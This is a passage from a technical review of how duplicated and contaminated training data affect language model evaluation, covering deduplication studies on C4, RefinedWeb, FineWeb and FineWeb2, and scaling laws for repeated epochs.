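Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added overlap deliberately, whereas researchers in the studies so far found overlap that was already present. They inserted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into general web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, using 20 training tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the solutions and the share of problems it answered correctly.

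For each number of copies R, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the test solutions:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the amount of training compute, and E(R) is the loss that the formula predicts with unlimited compute. C₀ and α are fitted constants, and this α is unrelated to the threshold in bpb(α). With no copies, E was 3.594 nats, a perplexity of 36. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347 nats, a perplexity of 1.04, which is nearly perfect prediction. Even with a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, which is lower than the formula predicts for any amount of training on the clean web text.

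The comparison with unlimited compute depends on extrapolating from five small models, with one training run for each setting. A safer conclusion is that a single copy of the test set in the training data measurably lowered the loss. That copy has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.2% of the smallest model's training text and 0.02% of the largest model's.

Loss improved with far fewer copies than problem-solving did. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved about as few problems as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, their score rose sharply to near its maximum. A model must reproduce a whole chain of tokens to give a memorised solution, whereas average loss improves when each token becomes slightly more probable. Perplexity is therefore more sensitive to slight contamination than a benchmark that requires complete answers.

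Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers to test whether the models had learned any mathematics. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, regardless of how many copies the model had seen. This is evidence that the models had memorised the problems, but the test was unlikely to detect a small improvement in skill, because models trained on clean text also solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems.

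The effect of a given number of copies also depends on the rest of the training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models for up to 16 times as long by adding fresh text, loss on MATH fell for lightly contaminated models and rose for heavily contaminated ones. Adding fresh text reduces the copies' share of the training data, so copy counts are not directly comparable between models trained for different lengths.

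### Duplicates inside the validation set

Repeated text in a validation set can shift the average loss. Suppose the set has 100 documents of equal length, of which 90 are distinct and 10 are copies of one other text. The average loss is 3.0 nats on the 90 distinct documents and 2.0 nats on the repeated text. The average over all 100 documents is (90 × 3.0 + 10 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.90 nats, a perplexity of 18.2. Counting the repeated text only once gives an average of 2.99 nats, a perplexity of 19.9.

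Allamanis expresses this in a general formula, where d is the share of documents that are surplus copies:

measured average = (1 − d) × (average with each text counted once) + d × (average over the surplus copies)

In the example, 9 of the 100 documents are extra copies, so the measured average is 0.91 × 2.99 + 0.09 × 2.0 = 2.90. Allamanis suggests that researchers who want to keep all the copies give each one a weight of 1/c, where c is the number of copies of that text. The ten copies together then count as one document, and the average returns to 2.99.

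Repeats also make the result look more precise than it is. The usual standard error, which describes how much an average would vary between random samples, is the standard deviation of the losses divided by the square root of the number of documents. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, 100 documents give a standard error of 0.8 / √100 = 0.08 nats. This formula assumes that the documents are independent. If ten of the 100 are copies of one text, they provide only one independent measurement, with ten times the weight of each other document. The correct standard error is then 0.8 × √(90 × 1² + 10²) / 100 ≈ 0.11 nats, about the same as for 53 distinct documents.

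To decide how much validation text they needed, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, drew 20 random samples of each of several sizes from C4's validation set and measured how much perplexity varied between them. Based on the results, they set a target of about one million tokens for each source in their benchmark, Paloma. The same number of tokens would give a less precise score for a source with many repeated documents.

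### Choosing between models

Overlap can change how models rank because it lowers loss more for models that memorise more of their training data. Lee and colleagues warn that it favours models and training settings that overfit the training set.

Suppose 5% of the validation tokens overlap with the training set. Model A has a loss of 3.00 nats on new text and 1.50 on the overlapping text, so its measured loss is 2.925. Model B is worse on new text, at 3.02, but it has memorised more of the overlapping text, where its loss is 0.50. Its measured loss is 2.894, so a developer who relies on this score will choose B.

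Let v be the share of validation tokens that overlap with the training text, m the memorising model's advantage on those tokens in nats per token, and g its disadvantage on new text in the same units. The memorising model gets the better score whenever v × m > (1 − v) × g. With v = 5% and m = 1 nat, overlap can hide a disadvantage on new text of up to 0.053 nats per token, or about 5% in perplexity.

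Very different models usually differ by far more than this. GROVER-XL's loss is 0.510 nats lower than GROVER-Base's on text without copies and 0.523 nats lower on the whole validation set, so overlap exaggerates the larger model's lead by less than 3%. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, reaches a similar conclusion about HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right continuation of a text. HellaSwag's items come from video captions and how-to articles, and some have exact matches in training corpora. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of items, although their scores differed less on the captions.

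Overlap between training and validation text is more likely to mislead developers when they compare close variants of one model. Extra passes over the training data improve memorisation, so perplexity on a contaminated validation set can keep falling after performance on new text has stopped improving, and a developer who relies on it will then stop training too late. Methods that reduce memorisation, such as stronger regularisation, can look worse than they are. Deduplicating the training data removes copies of validation text that had lowered perplexity, so the validation score may not show the benefits of deduplication.

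To check for overlap, Allamanis recommends testing a method that only memorises, such as one that copies the answer from the most similar training example. If this method does surprisingly well compared with the usual models, the test set probably overlaps with the training set.

### Removing overlap

Lee and colleagues kept the held-out copy and deleted the matching training documents. This removes little training text, since only 1.59% of training documents in C4 had a near-duplicate in the validation set. The deleted documents are mainly texts with many copies, because each extra copy makes it more likely that one ends up in the validation set. Some common templates may therefore disappear entirely from training but remain in validation, which can make the score slightly too pessimistic for a model that will be used on text containing those templates.

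Deleting near-duplicate documents also leaves in short duplicated passages inside long documents. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to a test document, as well as Wikitext103's articles, and still obtained the perplexity of 3.92.

For Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues search for matching paragraphs instead. They record every evaluation paragraph in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can quickly check whether an item is in a set. The filter never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. They check every training paragraph against it and delete the whole document if a single paragraph matches. They ignore paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens, since many of these recur by chance.

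Paragraph matching against the evaluation texts removed between 0.002% and 2.75% of the documents in six training corpora, with the highest rate in The Pile. The rate for C4 was 0.01%, lower than the 1.59% that Lee and colleagues found, partly because the evaluation texts differ and partly because a single changed word prevents a paragraph match.

Magnusson and colleagues did not apply their method to code, which consists largely of short, often repeated lines. They note that the method tends to delete long works that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, because any quoted paragraph in the evaluation text removes the entire work. This is acceptable in a controlled experiment, but they advise caution for models meant for general use.

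Matching short runs of tokens can find copies even when some of the wording has changed. According to Lee and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 removed any training text that shared one run of 13 tokens with an evaluation text. A rule this strict also removes documents that share only a stock phrase. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a less strict rule, with a threshold of 30% of a validation text's 13-token runs. Beam's developers chose this rule after testing how many copies different settings caught and how many unrelated documents those settings removed.

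That threshold allows substantial copying. A 500-token article has 488 runs of 13 tokens, so a training document can contain an unbroken passage of 158 tokens from it and still fall just below 30%. Small edits can also bring a copy of the whole article below the threshold. If every eighteenth token is different, only 5 of every 18 runs remain intact, or 28%.

*Gaperon* reports that some filters for selecting high-quality text increase the proportion of leaked benchmark items in the training mixture, because they favour text that resembles the benchmarks. An overlap rate measured before filtering may therefore be too low for the final training data.

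Developers can also reduce overlap by changing how they split the data. In one large collection of Java code, 24.1% of test files had a duplicate in the training set when Allamanis assigned files at random, but only 8.9% did when all files from a project stayed together. Splitting by project prevents overlap from copies within a project, but not from copies shared between projects.

Researchers can also test models on text published after the training data was collected. Borgeaud and colleagues assembled Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after their training text was collected. RETRO still outperformed the ordinary models on these articles, which supports the conclusion from bpb(α) that it did not rely only on copying. However, recent text can repeat older text. Allamanis points out that programmers paste old code into new files, and Borgeaud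 and colleagues had to remove new articles that closely resembled training documents. Recent text may also be harder to predict because it concerns new events, and it no longer avoids overlap once developers train on later data.

Some researchers leave a small overlap in place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested ways of altering training text, such as replacing some tokens at random, to help a model benefit from more passes over the same 75 million tokens. Their validation set contained 45 documents (about 0.8% of the set) that also appeared word for word in the training set. They kept these documents and did not search for near-duplicates. Their reasons were that the two sets shared no web addresses, that most of the 45 documents were boilerplate pages, and that the creators of the source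 corpus had already deduplicated it.

Losses in the study were around 4 nats per token. If the duplicates make up 0.8% of the tokens, predicting them perfectly would lower a model's measured loss by at most roughly 0.008 × 4 = 0.032 nats. The main result, a fall in the lowest validation loss from 4.015 to 3.805, is more than six times as large. But Chen and colleagues also compare methods whose losses differ by only 0.02 nats, and duplicates could have affected those comparisons.

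It is unclear which model any bias would favour. The alterations should make memorisation harder, which would favour the unaltered model. But the best altered model had more chances to memorise, since it reached its lowest loss after 68 passes over the data, compared with 16 for the unaltered one. Near-duplicates could add to the overlap, but memorisation alone could explain the main result only if near-duplicates and exact copies together made up at least about 5% of the validation tokens.

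## What happens when models are retrained with duplicates removed

Scores split by overlap are for a model that has already trained on duplicates. To see what it would have learned without them, researchers retrain it on a cleaned corpus and score both versions on the same text. Lee and colleagues did this with C4 and compared perplexities. Later researchers used much larger web collections, relied mostly on benchmarks, and found that removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model.

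### Three versions of C4

Lee and colleagues trained models on the original C4 and on two cleaned versions. For one version they deleted near-duplicate documents. For the other they kept every document but removed extra copies of passages at least 50 tokens long.

| Training corpus | Documents | Tokens | Training steps for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 365 million | 177.3 billion | 152,000 |
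| Near-duplicate documents removed | 350 million | 173.7 billion | 146,000 |
| Repeated passages removed | 365 million | 165.4 billion | 152,000 |

They trained four models on each version, one with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 110 million. The three small models started from different random values, so the spread between them shows how much perplexity varies by chance. All twelve models used the same tokenizer.

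Training the large models took about two passes over their documents. Each pass used at most 512 tokens from each document, so it included only a random excerpt of a long one. The original corpus contained 61,036 copies of the wedding sentence, so training on that corpus could still include the sentence up to about 122,000 times.

Lee and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the data, so the model trained without near-duplicates took 4% fewer steps. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that reduction should raise the loss by only about 0.003 nats. The shorter training also saved an estimated 230 kilowatt-hours of electricity, several times the 41.5 kilowatt-hours used to search for near-duplicates.

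### Perplexity before and after

The effect on perplexity depended on the validation text.

| Validation text | Effect of removing duplicates from the training data |
|---|---|
| C4, whole validation set | Little difference |
| C4, documents without near-duplicates | Little difference |
| C4, documents with a near-duplicate in the training set | Clearly higher perplexity, especially after passage removal |
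| LM1B (sentences from news commentary) | Lowest perplexity after near-duplicate removal |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | Lowest perplexity after near-duplicate removal; passage removal also lowered the large model's perplexity, by almost 3 points |

Removing duplicates appears to harm the model if it is evaluated only on the overlapping C4 documents, to help it if it is evaluated only on Wikipedia, and to have no effect if it is evaluated only on C4's standard validation set.

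The retrained models have higher perplexity on overlapping documents because they could not memorise that text, which was only in the original model's training data. This barely changes the overall C4 perplexity because only 4.6% of validation documents overlap. If the loss on those documents rises by 0.2 nats and all documents are equally long, the average loss rises by only 0.009 nats, which raises perplexity by about 1%.

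Removing duplicated passages raised perplexity on the overlapping documents more than removing duplicated documents did. Lee and colleagues caution against ranking the two methods on this basis, since each has its own threshold and other thresholds could have given a different result.

The C4 documents without near-duplicates are the best test of how well the models predict new web pages of the same kind. On those documents, models trained on deduplicated data reached about the same perplexity as models trained on the original data, with a smaller amount of distinct text and, in one case, fewer training steps.

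The extra text that replaces duplicates can explain only a small part of the improvement on other corpora. Lee and colleagues report that removal lowered perplexity by up to 10%, which is a fall in loss of about 0.105 nats. Passage removal freed about 7% of the training tokens for other text, and by the scaling law 7% more data should lower the loss by only about 0.005 nats. The rest of the improvement may arise because heavy repetition does harm out of proportion to its share of the tokens, or because the cleaned corpora contain fewer templates and so resemble Wikipedia and news more closely. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the small models' perplexities varied by about 1 point, well below the 3-point improvement on Wikipedia. However, Lee and colleagues trained only one large model on each version, so they did not measure the variation at that size.

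### Copied output

Removing duplicates had a much clearer effect on the text the models generated. Lee and colleagues had each large model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. After one epoch, the share of copied tokens was 1.93% for the model trained on the original corpus, 0.19% for the one trained with duplicate documents removed, and 0.14% for the one trained with duplicate passages removed.

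They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of real documents to continue. The table shows the share of copied tokens after two epochs.

| Source of the opening 32 tokens | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening given | 1.57% | 0.26% | 0.17% |
| Training documents with duplicates | 34.34% | 3.15% | 4.67% |
| Training documents without duplicates | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.23% |
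| Validation documents with a duplicate in training | 15.32% | 1.52% | 0.25% |
| Validation documents without duplicates | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

Removing duplicate documents cut copying of training text about tenfold when the prompt was the opening of a duplicated document, but made no difference when the document had no duplicates. Models trained on the cleaned data still copied more from documents that had been duplicated than from others, which suggests that the searches for duplicates missed some repeated text.

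Most of the copied output came from advertisements. Lee and colleagues did not separate harmful copying, such as reproducing a phone number, from harmless stock phrases. In their experiments, removing duplicates sharply reduced copying but barely changed perplexity on C4 documents without near-duplicates, so perplexity on new text is a poor guide to copying.

### Stricter removal from C4

Muennighoff and colleagues applied a far stricter rule to the same corpus, deleting every document that shared a run of 100 characters with any other document. In English, 100 characters are about 25 tokens, half the length that Lee and colleagues required, and here a single match removed the whole document. This left 21 billion tokens, about 12% of C4.

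They then trained models of 146 million parameters for varying numbers of epochs on 100 million unique tokens from either ordinary C4 or the strictly cleaned version. They scored every model on ordinary C4 validation text. The models trained on cleaned text had a higher loss, but the best number of epochs was 59 for both datasets.

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the validation set, which had not been cleaned in the same way. It still contained common repeated sequences that the other models had probably memorised. These sequences were rare in the cleaned training text, so models trained on it predicted them poorly.

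This comparison involves less repetition than it seems to, because the sample of 100 million tokens is only about 0.06% of C4. If Muennighoff and colleagues drew it at random, a text with two copies in C4 would almost never appear in the sample twice, while the wedding sentence would appear about 34 times. Only the most common templates would repeat much. The two samples therefore differed mainly in the kind of text they contained, and the result is weak evidence about whether training on ordinary documents twice helps or harms a model. The small number of repeats may also explain why the best number of epochs stayed the same, since training for 59 epochs repeats every text 59 times anyway.

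Muennighoff and colleagues also tested larger models on 19 language tasks. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect result. This time they included OSCAR, a noisier web corpus than C4.

| Corpus | Parameters | Training tokens | Score, original text | Score, cleaned text | Epochs on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 20.9 | 19.1 | 2.6 |
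| C4 | 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 22.2 | 20.5 | 4 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 19.4 | 21.2 | 6 |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 21.4 | 22.8 | Less than 1 |

Cleaning lowered the average score on C4 but raised it on OSCAR. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that developers with limited data should use such filters only on noisy corpora.

The evidence against cleaning C4 is weaker than it appears from the average scores. Two tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and CB (only 56 items), account for all of the fall in the smaller model's average and most of the fall in the larger one's. Without them, cleaning raised the smaller model's average from 21.0 to 21.3 and lowered the larger model's from 23.0 to 22.7. Cleaning also raised both models' scores on several tasks that require choosing a plausible continuation or explanation, such as COPA and StoryCloze.

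Removing duplicates left too little of C4 to fill the training run, so the larger model saw every remaining document four times (f = 100%, R = 4). The C4 experiment therefore compares scattered natural duplicates with uniform repetition, and neither run shows what four times as much clean, fresh text would have done. The larger OSCAR model avoids this problem because Muennighoff and colleagues used a more permissive search for duplicates, which left 94 billion tokens, enough for the whole run.

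### Benchmarks for web-scale collections

A validation set taken from one version of a corpus favours models trained on that version. Researchers who compare cleaning methods therefore tend to use benchmarks, which do not come from any of the training sets. However, benchmark results are harder to relate to perplexity, since a benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills.

Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on text from three stages of producing RefinedWeb, a web collection of about 5 trillion tokens: the raw text, the text left by their quality filters, and the final version without duplicates. All models of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. Each model's score is its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

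| Version of the text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Quality filters only | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Quality filters, then duplicates removed | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing duplicates added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one, while quality filtering added 1.6 and 0.8. Deduplication also discarded about half of the text that the quality filters had kept.

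The researchers then removed duplicates from four existing corpora without applying any other filter. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on OSCAR-22.01, 1.1 on The Pile, 0.6 on OSCAR-21.09 and 0.2 on C4. The corpora that lost the most text gained the most accuracy. Quality filtering alone was less reliable, changing accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.8 points.

The gain on C4 is too small to be strong evidence by itself. The evidence on The Pile is mixed, since Penedo and colleagues note that the developers of Pythia, a family of open models, removed duplicates from that dataset and found little effect on benchmarks.

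Two further tests compared methods of removal. In the first, a weaker near-duplicate search, with settings like those The Pile's creators had used, found fewer duplicates and led to worse models. In the second, the researchers tried cutting out the repeated passages, deleting the whole document, and leaving the passages in place but excluding them from the training loss, so that the model still received them as context but was not trained to predict them. This choice mattered less than the search settings, and benchmark scores hardly differed. The broken sentences that cutting leaves behind therefore do not seem to do much harm.

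### Removal across crawls

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The FineWeb Datasets* that thorough removal of duplicates is not always worthwhile. They had started from the opposite assumption, which the RefinedWeb results suggested. They built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each from one crawl of the web, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering.

In their first attempt, they removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest and deleting any document that matched one they had already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens. To test each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. Models trained on the deduplicated data scored little better than models trained on the data with all its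 duplicates, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

The researchers then examined a snapshot from 2013, from which they had kept about 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. They removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the result and another on the kept text. The model trained on the discarded text did better. Inspecting both sets, they found that the kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

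The order of processing helps to explain this. A good page that stays online for ten years appears in many snapshots, and the procedure kept only its newest copy. The 2013 snapshot therefore retained only text with no match in any later one, such as pages that had soon disappeared, including many spam pages.

Removing duplicates across snapshots can greatly increase the share of junk in a corpus. Suppose each of ten snapshots contains the same 90 good pages, plus 10 junk pages that appear in no other snapshot. Junk makes up 10% of the collection. Removing duplicates across all ten snapshots leaves 90 good pages and 100 junk pages, so junk now makes up 53%. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot changes nothing, and the share stays at 10%.

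The second attempt deduplicated each snapshot separately. This kept 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as before, and models trained on a sample of them matched the performance of models trained on RefinedWeb. A page could now remain once in every snapshot that contained it, so long-lived pages tended to appear more often in the data than short-lived ones.

Penedo and colleagues next tried to remove some of the remaining repetition with simpler methods, which they applied across all snapshots.

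| Further removal | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 trillion |
| Keep one document per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each line of at least 10 words, then drop documents with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

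All four methods produced worse models than no further removal, by different amounts. Keeping one document per URL is mild by most standards, since it mainly affects repeated crawls of the same page, but it still reduces the weight of pages that stayed online longer.

The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of removing duplicates comes from clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents. Clusters of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, may consist mainly of ordinary pages that the crawler visited repeatedly. Deleting these copies can do harm because it gives more weight to text that occurs only once. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments did not vary cluster size directly. They add that filtering out poor text may work better on this part of the data than removing duplicates.

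That suggestion may explain why the FineWeb and RefinedWeb results differ. If strict quality filters have already deleted most of the junk, removing duplicates increases its share of the data by less. RefinedWeb's developers applied line-by-line corrections and other filters before searching for duplicates, whereas FineWeb's developers removed duplicates after only basic filtering. The two collections differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains untested.

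### How much repetition these tests contain

A test model trains on a small sample of the corpus, and most duplicates never meet in a small sample. Suppose a document has c copies in the corpus and the training run uses a random fraction p of it. If one copy is in the sample, the chance that at least one other copy is there too is

1 − (1 − p)^(c − 1)

Penedo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens made up of 100 identical snapshots. Every document has 100 copies, so a model that trained on the whole corpus would see each one 100 times. The formula gives these results for smaller training runs:

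| Training tokens | Fraction of the corpus (p) | Sampled documents with another copy in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 28 billion | 0.14% | 13% |
| 100 billion | 0.5% | 39% |
| 350 billion | 1.75% | 83% |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 99% |

Most of FineWeb's tests of quality filters used 28 billion tokens, but a sample of that size looks almost free of duplicates even when 99% of the full corpus is redundant. The researchers therefore used 350 billion tokens to study the effect of removing duplicates.

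Even that is not enough to show how much moderate repetition harms a model. FineWeb's two versions contain 20 trillion and 4 trillion tokens, which implies that a distinct text had about five copies on average after duplicates were removed within each snapshot. For a text with five copies, the formula gives a 7% chance that a sampled copy is accompanied by another copy in the same sample. Models trained on either version were therefore trained on most texts only once, but the two versions gave them different texts. The experiment gives good evidence that removing duplicates across snapshots selects worse text, but it hardly tests whether five copies would harm a model trained on all 20 trillion tokens.

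The same reasoning applies to RefinedWeb's smaller tests, where the models used 27 billion tokens from a much larger collection, so few texts other than very common templates can have appeared twice. Its developers' test on OSCAR-22.01 is different because that corpus has only about 283 billion tokens. A run of 27 billion tokens uses almost a tenth of it, so a text with 100 copies would appear about ten times. Removing duplicates also produced the largest gain on that corpus. More repetition in the training run may be part of the reason, although OSCAR-22.01 had also undergone less cleaning than the others.

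### Keeping some of the copies

If copies are partly a sign of quality, a developer may want to remove most copies of a text but still give it some extra weight in training. Removing duplicates within each crawl roughly does this, since it leaves at most one copy of a text per crawl. Other rules set the number of copies directly.

*UltraData-Code*'s rule of keeping half of each cluster leaves the largest clusters enormous. A sub-linear rule, such as keeping the square root of the number of copies, shrinks large clusters much more than small ones. A cap or a table of fixed weights sets an absolute limit. *FineWeb2* describes a table of weights from 3 to 10 that matches the one K2-V2's developers used. The following comparison shows how many copies of a text would remain under each rule.

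| Copies in the corpus | One copy overall | One copy per crawl, 96 crawls | Half of each cluster | Square root | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 to 50 | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 | at most 96 | 250 | 22 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 1 | at most 96 | 50,000 | 316 | 10 |

All of these rules except the first give the most weight to the texts with the most copies or, for per-crawl removal, to the texts found in the most crawls. *FineWeb2* argues that the most duplicated documents are generally of lower quality and should get less weight. It adds that fixed weights do not carry over between languages, because smaller corpora have smaller clusters of duplicates.

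FineWeb2's developers therefore chose a method they call rehydration. They first remove near-duplicates across all crawls in a language and record how many documents each cluster had. Then they restore copies according to how well documents from clusters of that size pass the quality filters:

1. Run the quality filters on the remaining documents and calculate the share that the filters remove overall.
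2. Calculate the same share separately for each cluster size.
3. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate.
4. Give a weight of 1 to every cluster size whose removal rate is above the overall rate.
5. For the cluster sizes in between, interpolate between these two weights.

For example, suppose the filters remove 40% of all documents but only 20% of those from the best cluster size. Documents from the best size appear ten times in the training data. If the filters remove 30% of documents from another size, linear interpolation gives a weight of 1 + 9 × (40 − 30)/(40 − 20) = 5.5. Documents from a size where the filters remove 45% appear once.

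In French, the removal rate was high for documents without any duplicates, fell for moderately duplicated ones and rose again for the 0.1% with the most copies. Most of the other languages the developers checked had a similar U-shaped curve, although its position shifted with the size of the corpus. The curve supports FineWeb's claim that both unique pages and the largest clusters contain much poor text, and it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they inspected the most frequent lines. Their approach to removing passages considers length as well as frequency, so a short common phrase and a long template can be treated differently.

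A filter's removal rate is only a stand-in for quality, so FineWeb2's developers checked it against training results. They trained separate models on documents with no duplicates, two duplicates, three or four duplicates, and so on. The results closely followed the removal rates. Because the developers had already reduced each cluster of duplicates to one document, these comparisons mainly reflect differences between the texts, not the effect of training on the same text repeatedly.

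The developers then tested the whole procedure in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, French and Swahili. For each language and each stage, they trained a model with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicates generally improved benchmark scores, but the gain varied widely between languages and had no clear relation to how much text a language had. Rehydration generally brought a further clear gain, including in languages where removal alone had helped little or not at all.

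Rehydration deliberately repeats documents, with R as high as 10 for some of them in a single pass over the data. The better scores mean that, in these runs, the benefit of more good text outweighed any harm from repeating it. The repetition may still have done some harm. Ten different documents of the same quality might have helped more, but rehydration can only repeat existing documents.

### Repetition, quality and quantity

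Removing duplicates changes at least three things at once. The model sees certain texts fewer times, the mix of topics and quality changes, and fewer distinct tokens remain when developers delete whole documents or passages that differ slightly from one another. The experiments above test cleaning policies that combine these changes, so none of them measures the effect of repetition alone.

The relative importance of quantity, repetition and the mix of text differs from case to case. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing duplicates changed the quantity of text only slightly, and the largest clusters contained tens or hundreds of thousands of documents, so repetition probably mattered a good deal. In FineWeb's comparison, both models trained on 350 billion tokens and saw few moderately duplicated texts more than once, so the mix of text is the more likely cause. When Muennighoff and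 colleagues strictly cleaned C4, the mix changed, and so little text remained that they had to repeat it.

Removing duplicates changes the mix of training text in several ways. In Beam's data, the near-duplicate search removed a larger share of general pages than of mathematical ones. Removing repeated passages can also delete credits naming a text's author or source, which Lee and colleagues point out often recur across documents. A model trained without these credits could learn the content without learning where it came from. Lee and colleagues also note that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, depend on memorisation, so removing copies might make a model worse at them, though their experiment did not test this.

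The apparent effect of removing duplicates also depends on how the model is scored. Removal can look harmful on the original validation set because the model memorises less. It can look better than it is if the validation set is cleaned in the same way as the training set, because the two then resemble each other. Benchmarks avoid both problems but may not measure benefits such as less copying.

To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher could replace each surplus copy with a fresh document of the same type, such as replacing a repeated news story with another story from the same agency. The topics, quality and number of training tokens would stay nearly the same. This is difficult with web text because the most duplicated pages often have no fresh equivalents. It is much easier to start with text that has few duplicates, choose part of it at random and repeat that part a known number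 of times. The repeated text then has the same average quality as the rest, so any difference in held-out loss comes from the repetition and the fresh text it displaces.

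## Repeating a whole corpus

Developers repeat a whole corpus when they have enough computing power to train on more text than is available. For example, the web text available in Basque or Slovenian comes to roughly 100 million tokens after filtering. Repeating the whole corpus gives every text the same repeat count R and, unlike in the deduplication studies, leaves the mix of topics and quality unchanged.

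### Two comparisons

To decide whether to continue training after the first pass, a developer with a fixed corpus needs to compare R passes with one pass over the same text. U is equal in both runs, but the longer run uses more compute. A developer who could collect more text needs to compare R passes over U tokens with one pass over R × U fresh tokens, where D and compute are equal and U differs. Excess loss, as defined earlier, is based on the second comparison.

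In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) made both comparisons. The table shows their results for a model with 59 million parameters.

| Epochs | Change in bpb against one pass over the same text | Change in bpb against an equal amount of fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.041 | +0.002 |
| 4 | −0.068 | +0.011 |
| 8 | −0.083 | +0.048 |
| 16 | −0.090 | +0.167 |
| 32 | −0.094 | +0.755 |

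The columns come from separate sets of runs. Every run in the first set used 1 billion unique tokens. Every run in the second trained on 3.2 billion tokens in total, so the unique text shrank to 100 million tokens at 32 epochs. Extra passes lowered the loss in the first column and raised it in the second. These results are consistent because training on repeated text can be better than stopping but worse than training on new text.

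Galactica's developers trained the 120-billion-parameter model for 4.25 epochs, and its validation loss fell throughout. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the developers did not train an equivalent model on fresh text for comparison.

### The four-epoch result

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4. Some runs lasted 1,500 epochs. Each smaller subset was contained in the larger ones, and they shuffled the text after every epoch.

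One group of experiments fixed the compute and varied the amount of unique text. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 178 billion tokens. Its validation loss was only 0.5% higher when it made four passes over 44 billion unique tokens than when every token was new. At a loss of 2 nats, that is 0.01 nats, or 1% higher perplexity. Average scores on 19 language tasks did not change significantly up to about four epochs, then began to drop.

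In another group of runs, they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens, then increased model size and the number of epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best models used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the most compute-efficient single-epoch run. These models took about 7,000 times the compute but reached less than half the loss, so a single pass leaves much unlearned when text is scarce.

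To predict such results, the researchers replaced D in the basic scaling law with a smaller number, the effective data D′. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. For four epochs, the calculation is:

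- (R − 1)/R* = 3/15.39 = 0.195
- 1 − e^(−0.195) = 0.177
- D′ = U + 15.39 × 0.177 × U = 3.73 × U, keeping more decimal places

Three repeats are thus worth 2.73 passes over fresh data, or 91% of the value of three fresh passes. The 15 repeats in a 16-epoch run are worth 9.6 fresh passes, or 64% of the value of 15. D′ never exceeds 16.39 × U, however long training continues.

### Larger models and rising loss

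In this formula, D′ grows with every epoch, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise. However, Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some of their own runs, including models trained for 44 epochs, and excluded those runs from the fit where they could identify them. They expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, could prevent the rise.

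Choosing a better R* would not fully solve the problem. If repeats were worthless, D′ would equal U and the formula would give the loss of a single epoch, which is the highest loss it can give. But of the 80 repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a one-epoch run on the same amount of text, 21 ended with a higher loss than that run, by up to 3.21 bpb.

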